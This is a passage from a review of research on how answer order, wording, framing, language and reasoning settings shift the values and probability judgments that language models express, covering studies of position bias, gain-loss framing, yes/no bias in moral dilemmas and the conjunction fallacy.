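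| Model | First program | Direct API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18) | no usable answers | 0.63 (4) |

Reasoning could plausibly explain the change in DeepSeek, but it cannot explain why Opus's extremity nearly doubled between the program and the direct API, because reasoning was off in both. Even with reasoning enabled, Opus used it on only 18% of the prompts.

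The route also changed which values the models favoured. Opus's probability of choosing a given value differed by an average of 31 percentage points per dilemma between the program and the direct API, and its preferred value reversed on four of the 18 dilemmas. The other three Claude models differed by 17 to 26 points. GPT-5.5 differed by less than one point between two routes but by about 25 through a third, so testing two routes may not reveal how much a model's choices depend on the route.

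Won and colleagues tested the influence of a system prompt by adding one written for a typical agent to direct API calls. It moved Opus by 17 points and Sonnet by 13. Opus had refused to choose in 85 of 720 runs without the prompt, and never refused with it. But the prompt didn't bring Opus's answers any closer to those it gave in Anthropic's program. A system prompt can therefore shift a value profile, but this experiment doesn't show what in the program's own prompt or settings caused the original shift.

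Miscounted refusals were another source of error. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, declined to choose in 26 of 40 runs on one dilemma, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The researchers' original software searched each reply for any A or B and recorded that letter as the choice, which made the dilemma look position-locked. It no longer looked that way when they accepted only replies that began with a letter.

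Won and colleagues don't treat the answers with reasoning as the model's true values. They conclude that researchers can't interpret a low extremity score until they have ruled out position lock, and they recommend reporting the number of locked dilemmas beside every such score.

### Where the effect is small

Some recent models show little position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models ranging from 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in five languages. The bias was strong in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. It was much weaker in the largest models, and those that reason at length before answering were "almost immune". *GYROval*, however, warns that prompting a model to reason step by step does not eliminate the bias. Both can be right if models trained to reason at length differ from ordinary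 models prompted to do so.

The clearest evidence against position bias comes from questions with right answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found no position bias in any of eight models. Shuffling changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions in the leading models and 25% to 30% in the small models. In the small models, about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which suggests random variation.

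*Bits or permutations?* reports a way to measure these two kinds of instability separately. When every option appears equally often in every position, the overall unevenness in a model's choice of letters equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which reordering changes the chosen option, and the skew is how unevenly the model chooses letters on those questions. A model can therefore have a high flip rate without favouring any letter, as the small models in the law school test seem to. A summary score can also stay stable while answers change. In *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, reversing the options affected the models' responses but moved the main summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584.

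When the right answer is clear, its probability is near 100%, so a label preference can change little. But when the content preference is only 0.5 in the log-odds equations above, a bias of 1 moves the probability of choosing the preferred answer from 82% in one order to 38% in the other. We may therefore learn little from tests with right answers about dilemmas in which a model's preference is weak.

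The same limit applies to *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026), which asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 factual yes/no questions, in English and Chinese, about communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. Of 396 combinations of model, language and question, 331 produced the same answer in three identical runs. When the instruction changed from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", 328 of those 331 (99.1%) kept the same answer. Comparing only the stable answers was the right way to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation, but it excluded the 65 unstable combinations, where order would be most likely to matter. The reversal also doesn't test for a general tendency to say yes, which would produce the same answer in either order.

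Position lock can be rare on value questions too. Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 their 18 dilemmas in English at five levels of reasoning effort. At every level, the model was locked on at most one dilemma and its extremity was between 0.93 and 0.96. This was true even at the two lowest levels, where it never used visible reasoning. In a separate Korean run with reasoning explicitly enabled, it was locked on three dilemmas and its extremity was 0.83. The two runs differed in both language and reasoning settings, so we can't tell which caused the different results.

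## Does wording with the same meaning shift the values a model expresses?

After fixing the order of questions and answers, a researcher still has to choose the wording. Framing in the strict sense changes only the wording and keeps the outcomes, their probabilities and the decision the same.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing problem comes from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In it, a disease threatens 600 people, and the reader chooses between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble.

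| Wording | Safe programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people are saved | 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise none |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do |

Both rows describe the same choice. The safe programme leaves 200 survivors, and the gamble leaves 200 on average (600 × 1/3). Yet people tend to choose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses.

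A language model's training data may contain this problem and its published result many times, so recent tests use new items. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four new scenarios with 600 units at stake. One is close to the original, and the others concern a reserve fund, storm damage to city equipment, and a wildfire. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 answered each scenario in both wordings, without reasoning first. In some runs, the model could first read two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects.

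| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

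The wording shifted all six models' choices in the same direction as people's. The smaller gaps with cards don't show that information reduces framing effects, because most of the details counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so more arguments for it could only raise how often they chose it under loss wording, which would narrow the gap. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this explanation, because its gap grew again when it read more cards.

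Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students decided after reading at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. But they always saw the two gain scenarios first and saw each topic in only one wording, so the difference may also reflect question order and subject matter. It therefore can't be used to show that the models are more susceptible to framing than people are.

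### Advice with room for doubt

Framing affects advice less when the model can answer "uncertain". Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law. Each stated either the chance of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the matching chance that it would not happen. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

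The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but only 42 comparisons (0.6%) went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Switching from gain to loss wording moved the advice from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 comparisons and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. These two shifts toward caution make up 92% of all changes. The share of answers that changed ranged from 22% in Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% in GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%.

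This pattern suggests that loss wording makes the action seem slightly riskier, which changes the answer in cases already close to a boundary. The models' own risk ratings support this. On a 1-to-5 scale, they rose by 0.29 points on average under loss wording, and by 0.54 when the chance of success was only 20%. A forced choice has no "uncertain" category for borderline cases to move into, which helps to explain why Chandramouli and Gernand found much larger effects.

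In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues converted the probabilities to a standard form, which cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. Part of that drop is expected because a standard form removes much of the wording difference that causes the changes.

Reasoning may protect a model when there is something to calculate. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles for money. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to the gain or loss version, while conversational models were highly sensitive, more so than people. However, the test may not have measured framing in the strict sense. Its formula is

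frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|,

where P is the share of choices for one of the two gambles. The score is highest when a model switches gambles between the versions. That would be sensible if the loss version turned a prize of $100 into a loss of $100, since the better gamble would become the worse one, but such a change alters the outcomes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is in the insensitive group in Ge and colleagues' test, yet it changed its advice in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. A difference between the tasks could explain this, since a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble with stated payoffs, but no calculation determines how high the chance of success must be to justify a change of career.

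### Inaction, or the word "no"?

Researchers disagree about both the nature and the size of the bias models show in moral dilemmas. The dispute starts from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues found that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A second study, with 490 participants, replicated this result and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not. Rewording the question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

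An example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy the two biases are to confuse. A driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for instructions, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other the friend is about to do it, and the question becomes "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?" Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should say yes to the first and no to the second, while someone who wants the deer to live should do the reverse. Two "no" answers favour opposite outcomes and have only inaction in common.

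Eight models gave two "no" answers in 6% to 55% of 218 such scenarios. Lee and colleagues compared larger and smaller models in three families, and the larger model did this less often in each. In Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The scenarios were unusually hard, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. The average rate of two "no" answers was about 30% in this set and 17% in the full pool it came from.

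In all of these questions, though, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that favours inaction gives the same answers as one that favours the word "no". To tell them apart, a researcher would need a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate of double "no", answered "yes" twice in 23% of the scenarios, which could likewise reflect a preference for acting or for the word "yes".

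### Separating the verdict from the word

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, argues that even the bias towards "no" combines several effects. When a prompt ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no", the answer "no" rejects the proposal, uses a particular word, and repeats the last option printed. Huang uses a crossed design to vary these three features independently. He tests ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations, on 20 dilemmas, 19 of which have the same story text as in Cheung and colleagues' materials.

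The first step is to ask about the same course of action twice, in separate conversations: "Do you APPROVE" of it, and "Do you OPPOSE" it? Let *p*₊ be the probability of endorsing the action when endorsement requires a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when it requires a "no". Then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋

| Hypothetical model | "Yes" to approve | "Yes" to oppose | Stance | Pull towards "yes" |
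|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly in favour | 100% | 0% | +1 | 0 |
| Firmly against | 0% | 100% | −1 | 0 |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| In favour, but leans towards "no" | 70% | 0% | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Symmetrisation adds the two probabilities to cancel the response bias, and subtracts them to cancel the opinion, leaving a measure of the bias. That bias could still come from either the word itself or its position in the prompt.

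The second step repeats both questions with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". If the model favours a word, the pull stays the same. If it favours the last option, the pull reverses. Half the sum of the two pulls therefore measures the word, and half their difference measures the position:

word = ½ (pull with "yes" first + pull with "no" first)

position = ½ (pull with "yes" first − pull with "no" first)

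When "yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, the strongest in the study, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a pull of −0.74, with −0.40 from the word and −0.33 from the position. Based on these components, Haiku's pull would almost disappear when "no" comes first, at about −0.07, while Sonnet's would remain near −0.48.

The word "no" still expresses a rejection, so the third step replaces "yes" with "A" and "no" with "B". Huang independently reverses the question, the meaning of the letters and the printed order, which gives eight versions. Averaging over them cancels the effects of opinion, letter and position, leaving only a preference for affirming or rejecting in itself. This preference was +0.04 in Sonnet 4.5 and +0.03 in Haiku 4.5, neither clearly different from zero. The models' apparent tendency to reject therefore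 came from favoring the word "no" and a particular position on the page.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its pull in the yes/no format was only −0.08, so an ordinary check with reversed questions would detect little bias, but when it answered with letters it had a preference of +0.42 for affirming. In the yes/no format, a tendency to affirm and a tendency towards the word "no" may cancel out, or the letters themselves may change how Luna answers.

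Luna's result also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the test with two fully reworded questions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of only switching "approve" to "oppose". Luna's preference for affirming shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, and its bias towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The decomposition therefore describes how a model responds to a particular pair of questions, and it can differ for another pair.

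### Weak opinions move most

Like a preference for a label, the pull of a word has most effect when the model is close to indifference. Huang measured each model's opinion separately, by asking it to rate the two courses of action on numerical scales with different ranges and wordings. The yes/no answers then follow the curve

*p*± = σ((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. Here *θ* is the opinion from the ratings, *m* is the model's susceptibility to the wording, and *s* is small if the model switches abruptly from no to yes as its opinion changes.

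Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. At *θ* = 0, the probability of endorsing the action is 88% with one wording and 12% with the other. At *θ* = 0.8, it is above 99% with both.

The curve helps to interpret small effects. GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, was close to indifferent on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still had almost no pull towards either word, so it was robust to that change. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small overall effect, but it was close to indifferent on only three dilemmas, and there the curve indicates a sizeable pull towards "no", partly offset by a preference for the first option.

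Letting a model reason reduces some of these effects but not others. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 points closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the preference for the last option but left the preference for "no" in place.

### What survives of the original finding

Huang tests the original claim most closely with question pairs like those of Cheung and colleagues. The score is the share of pairs where the model answers "no" to both questions minus the share where it answers "yes" to both, so a model that answered at random would score about zero.

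| Model, without reasoning | Prompt ends "yes or no" | Prompt ends "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The excess of "no" answers is real and persists in models much newer than those in the original study. Printed order accounts for most of the excess in Haiku, little of it in Sonnet, and none of it in Luna. The results count against reading "no" as a moral judgment against the proposal, at least for the two Claude models. The tendency is also not universal, since Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes" in the approve/oppose test.

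The bias towards inaction is a separate claim, and Huang's decomposition doesn't settle it. Huang classifies the options by whether they follow a moral rule or a comparison of costs and benefits, and either kind of option can involve acting or not acting. Lee and colleagues' questions don't settle it either, because "no" always means inaction. The same crossed design could test it if "yes" meant acting in half of the questions and refraining in the other half, with both printed orders used in each half.

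Researchers can also avoid the problem by not supplying answer words. Huang asked models to state in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified the replies. The two classifiers found the same clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies and never assigned opposite decisions when both considered a reply clear. The median correlation between these decisions and the numerical ratings was 0.87 across 21 configurations.

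### Paraphrases and formats

Smaller changes in wording can shift the price a model puts on a user's time. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models, all now outdated, to accept or decline offers on a user's behalf, such as a refund for waiting an extra hour. They defined the price of the wait as the payment at which the model accepts the offer half the time. When the user asked for help in the first person, the price rose from €0.20 to €1.19 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from €1.82 to €4.41 in DeepSeek-V3. It fell from €5.32 to €2.49 in GPT-4o and from €11.09 to €6.74 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

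These shifts aren't pure framing effects, because the two prompts give the model different roles. The original tells it to make all of the user's decisions independently, while the new one asks for help with a decision. Adding a single space doesn't change a prompt's meaning, but Cedro and colleagues found by accident that it could change Gemini's answer from accept to reject, even with the temperature at zero.

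Formatting affects the results whichever way researchers record the answer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared the next-token readout, the probability of each option's full text, and written answers on questions from the World Values Survey. They added an unrelated example question or began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and separately changed the labels and their order. Results from all three methods varied widely under these changes. On moral dilemmas, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found models highly sensitive to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

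In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) report far more stability. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether advice to a user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values, and its answers were 92% consistent across versions of the prompt. With only three possible answers, this measure records the direction of the model's attitude to a value but misses most changes in its strength. A model whose support for tradition fell from strong to mild would still answer "encourage". Cedro and colleagues' prices do capture such changes, so the same model could look stable on this measure and erratic on theirs.

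### The language of the prompt

Translation has produced some of the largest shifts. Cedro and colleagues presented the waiting offer to the same six models in four languages. The table shows the price in euros of a one-hour wait.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
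| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

*GYROval* gave 11 models the same value scenarios in English and Russian and found that the ranking of the models held across languages. This is compatible with shifts in the values each model expresses, because a ranking can stay the same while every score changes. *GYROval* also reports that absolute scores can shift by more than 20% of the scale when the presentation changes.

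The prices partly show the same thing. From English to Dutch, the only change in the ranking of the six models is that Mixtral and Claude swap places. In French, Llama and DeepSeek swap as well. The ranking changes more in Chinese, where Llama goes from the second-lowest price to refusing €1,000. A ranking measured in one language may therefore hold in another, though not reliably, while a statement such as "this model values an hour of waiting at €1" applies only to the language of the test.

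### When a different answer is reasonable

A changed answer is clearly an error only if the new wording could not have given the model relevant information. Adding a space or replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes" gives no information about a dilemma, but other changes, such as a switch of language, might. A user who writes in French may live where prices differ, and Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were using language as a clue to the cost of living. The pattern of prices gave this idea little support, and a difference in living costs could hardly explain a price above €1,000 for an hour's wait.

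Even the disease problem is somewhat ambiguous. "200 people are saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people die" could mean at least 400. Someone who read the sentences that way would have good reason to prefer the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Writing "exactly 200 are saved and exactly 400 die" in both versions would remove this ambiguity, and any remaining shift in preference would be harder to justify.

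The questions about approving and opposing have a similar weakness, because a person with no strong view can honestly say no to both. Huang acknowledges that forced answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency, but gives reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the bias. The models nearly always committed to a decision when they answered freely, and the bias towards "no" shrank sharply when arbitrary labels replaced the words. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to indifferent on nearly every dilemma, yet the bias was −0.70 in one and −0.03 in the other.

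Removing every effect of wording could also make a model worse at understanding people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a paper on removing such biases, notes that mental shortcuts often work well for people and suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. By that standard, extra caution might be useful when a worried patient describes an operation by its chance of failure, because the wording may reveal what the patient fears. The same caution would be a fault if the wording came from a hospital's standard form.

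## Do models judge a conjunction more probable than its parts?

It is often debatable whether a new wording justifies a new answer. Judgments of probability allow a firmer test, because the rules of probability fix how some answers must relate to each other, whatever the facts are. According to the conjunction rule, two things can't both be true more often than either one is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

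People often judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared about social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people they asked thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

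Suppose someone gives Linda a 10% chance of being a bank teller and an 80% chance of being a feminist. Giving her a 30% chance of being both is a single fallacy, because 30% exceeds only one of those probabilities. Giving her an 85% chance of being both is a double fallacy, because 85% exceeds both probabilities. The *disjunction fallacy* is judging "A or B" less probable than A alone or B alone.

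### A famous question and its variants

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) summarises early tests in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often committed the conjunction fallacy and GPT-4 did so less often. Like the disease problem, the Linda problem is now a poor test because it is probably in the models' training data.

A model's answers to the original problem can be misleading. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original problem and wrong in all 500 responses to an adapted version. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was above 94%.

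Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev was wrong in 54% of its responses. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. It was right 52% of the time when the conjunction was listed second and 40% when it was listed first. In two scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. A correct answer to the Linda problem is weak evidence that a model will answer other versions correctly, though Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove Jev had memorised the problem.

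A model's familiarity with the Linda problem can also interfere with its answer to an easier version. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement, so the description now gives the answer. The paper presents a solution by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, as an example of "context corruption", in which the original puzzle affects how a model responds to the altered one.

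Some chat models make few or no conjunction errors on new items. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found error rates in English of 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. But all five models broke another rule in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Under that rule, a probability should keep rising or falling as evidence in one direction gets stronger. A model can therefore obey the conjunction rule and still give incoherent probabilities.

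Wording also affects how models reason about conjunctions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on the tempting but invalid inference that if two things are each probable, then both together are probable. For example, two independent events that each have a 60% chance occur together only 36% of the time. On average, models rejected the inference 12.8 percentage points more often when it concerned two people at one activity than when it concerned one person at two activities. One Claude Sonnet model was 96.5% accurate on the two-person version and 56.5% accurate on the one-person version.

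### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Imannezhad and colleagues made the closest comparison between a model and people. They used a survey that Pothos and other psychologists ran shortly before the 2020 American presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities, from 0 to 100, about Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states. One group judged Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and another judged Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Six questions concerned a single state. The other 72 were split equally among "A and B", "A or B", and "A given B", with each combination in both orders.

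The researchers ran one session with OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) for each of 553 participants. The opening prompt gave the participant's age, gender, education and home state, repeated the instructions to answer intuitively that the participants had received, and told the model to respond as if it didn't know the election result. The model's context included this prompt and the seven most recent questions and answers.

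| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error when two opposites should sum to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error when four joint outcomes should sum to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

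The opposites are a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state. The four joint outcomes are the possible combinations of winners in two states, and people's probabilities for these often summed to more than 2. GPT-5 judged about one conjunction in a thousand more probable than both of its parts, while people did so for more than one in five.

GPT-5 was therefore much more coherent than the participants on the same questions, but the conditions differed. The prompt asked for first impressions, but the model ran at its default "medium" reasoning effort, which lets it reason before answering. The results don't show how people would do if they worked through each question.

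### Consistency alone can explain the correlation

Imannezhad and colleagues take the 0.97 correlation as a sign that one mechanism causes both kinds of error, though they caution that the language model's low error rates might have produced it. They also think the results match an early quantum model of judgment, which allows single fallacies but not double ones. The correlation would also follow if the language model answered consistently about opposites, a simpler explanation that they don't consider.

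GPT-5's probabilities for a result and its opposite sum almost exactly to 1. Suppose it also answers "A or B" as one minus the probability of neither:

P(A or B) = 1 − P(not A and not B)

Since P(A) = 1 − P(not A), subtracting gives

P(A) − P(A or B) = P(not A and not B) − P(not A)

The model has committed a disjunction fallacy if the left side is positive, and a conjunction fallacy about the opposite events if the right side is positive. Because the two sides are equal, every disjunction error is also a conjunction error of the same size.

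Suppose the model gives Trump a 68% chance in Ohio and 91% in Missouri, leaving Biden with 32% and 9%. If it then gives Trump a 70% chance of winning both, it commits a conjunction fallacy of two points, because 70% exceeds the 68% for Ohio. Biden's chance of winning at least one state is the remaining 30%, which is two points below his 32% chance in Ohio alone and is therefore a disjunction fallacy.

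The survey included every combination of winners, so each "or" question had a matching "and" question. If both conditions held exactly, each session would have the same average error for conjunctions and disjunctions, and the correlation would be 1 whatever caused the errors. The nearly identical rates of single and double fallacies fit this explanation but don't establish it, because people's rates were also similar while their errors were uncorrelated. But people's answers violated the first condition by a wide margin, so the equation doesn't apply to them.

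Imannezhad and colleagues report testing the first condition but not the second. They could use their data to check whether the answer to "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" equals 100 minus the answer to "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri", as it should. The relation can't have been exact in a later version of the experiment about the 2028 election, because 12.9% of conjunctions but 14.7% of disjunctions contained a fallacy.

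The choice of states probably raised the correlation as well. Both error rates differed strongly between the two sets of states, and the correlation was calculated across sessions from both. Calculating it separately for each set would remove this influence. Even a high correlation within each set wouldn't favour the quantum model over another account in which answers about opposites stay consistent.

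### Memory, personas and a known result

The model's short memory may have helped it give opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%. The six questions about single states came first, so all the earlier answers were still visible when the model reached the sixth. After giving Biden 32% in Ohio, it could get Trump's 68% by subtraction.

Later models do worse when researchers ask the two questions in separate conversations. Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. GPT-5.4's two answers summed to 110% on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's to about 95%. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the models reported it and the bias disappeared. The election and exam questions differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much GPT-5 relied on its visible answers.

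The same memory limit could have caused some conjunction errors. The model soon lost access to its answers about single states, so it judged most conjunctions without the numbers that its new answers should not exceed. Imannezhad and colleagues count any excess, even one point, as a fallacy.

GPT-5's average answers gave Trump about a 91% chance in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. If the two states tend to vote the same way, his chance of winning both is only slightly below 68%. A small change in the model's estimate for Ohio could then produce a single fallacy, while a double fallacy would require an answer above 91% for winning both. Slight inconsistency between answers could therefore produce occasional single fallacies and almost no double ones, even if the model has no special way of judging conjunctions.

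*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses a design that could help separate these influences. For each of 20 new character sketches and 15 pairs of events, the model answers questions about A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", either in four separate calls or together in one. Jhang points out that random variation between calls can look like a conjunction error, while asking the questions together makes the logical constraint visible. GPT-5's sessions fell between these two conditions, and Imannezhad and colleagues didn't vary the length of the memory.

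The personas' age, gender and education had no clear effect on either fallacy rate, apart from a modest interaction between gender and education for disjunctions. The 553 sessions are therefore closer to repeated runs of one model than to 553 different respondents.

GPT-5 may also have known who won in 2020, whatever the prompt told it to assume. It gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it wasn't simply repeating the result. To test whether this knowledge mattered, Imannezhad and colleagues ran 100 of the personas on the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. Errors became less common, so knowledge of the result can't explain why GPT-5 made so few. It's unclear why errors fell, because the new version changed both the year and the candidates.

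### The law of total probability

The law of total probability is a stricter test. It requires a direct probability to match the one obtained by dividing the question into cases:

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z)

The two products are the probabilities of "X and Z" and "X and not Z". Neither can be negative, so neither can exceed P(X). The law therefore implies the conjunction rule, and also requires the two probabilities to add up to exactly P(X).

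Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models follow this law when they have to infer Z from evidence. In one problem, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and their past accuracy suggests which of them are careful. The correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

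0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asks for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer calculated from the cases. For example, a direct answer of 40% and a calculated answer of 30.7% would give a residual of about 0.41. The test compares the model's answers only with each other, so a coherent model can still be wrong.

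Some residuals come from unstable answers rather than inconsistent judgments. To tell them apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Noise is the typical variation in the residual between wordings. The persistent part is what remains after averaging over the wordings and correcting for the noise still left in that average:

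persistent² = average of (mean residual for each problem)² − noise² / 3

| Model | Average size of residual | Noise from rewording | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
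| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The first column uses a different average and covers more problems than the other two, so its figures can be compared between models but not with the other columns. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average residual is less than two percentage points.

GLM and Gemini have the same average residual, but apparently for different reasons. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers should reduce the error. Gemini's inconsistencies tend to persist across wordings, so averaging would leave much of the error. However, the intervals overlap, and the estimates of persistent error are based on only 83 sets of answers. Imannezhad and colleagues didn't repeat their questions in different wordings, so their 18.8% combines both kinds of error.

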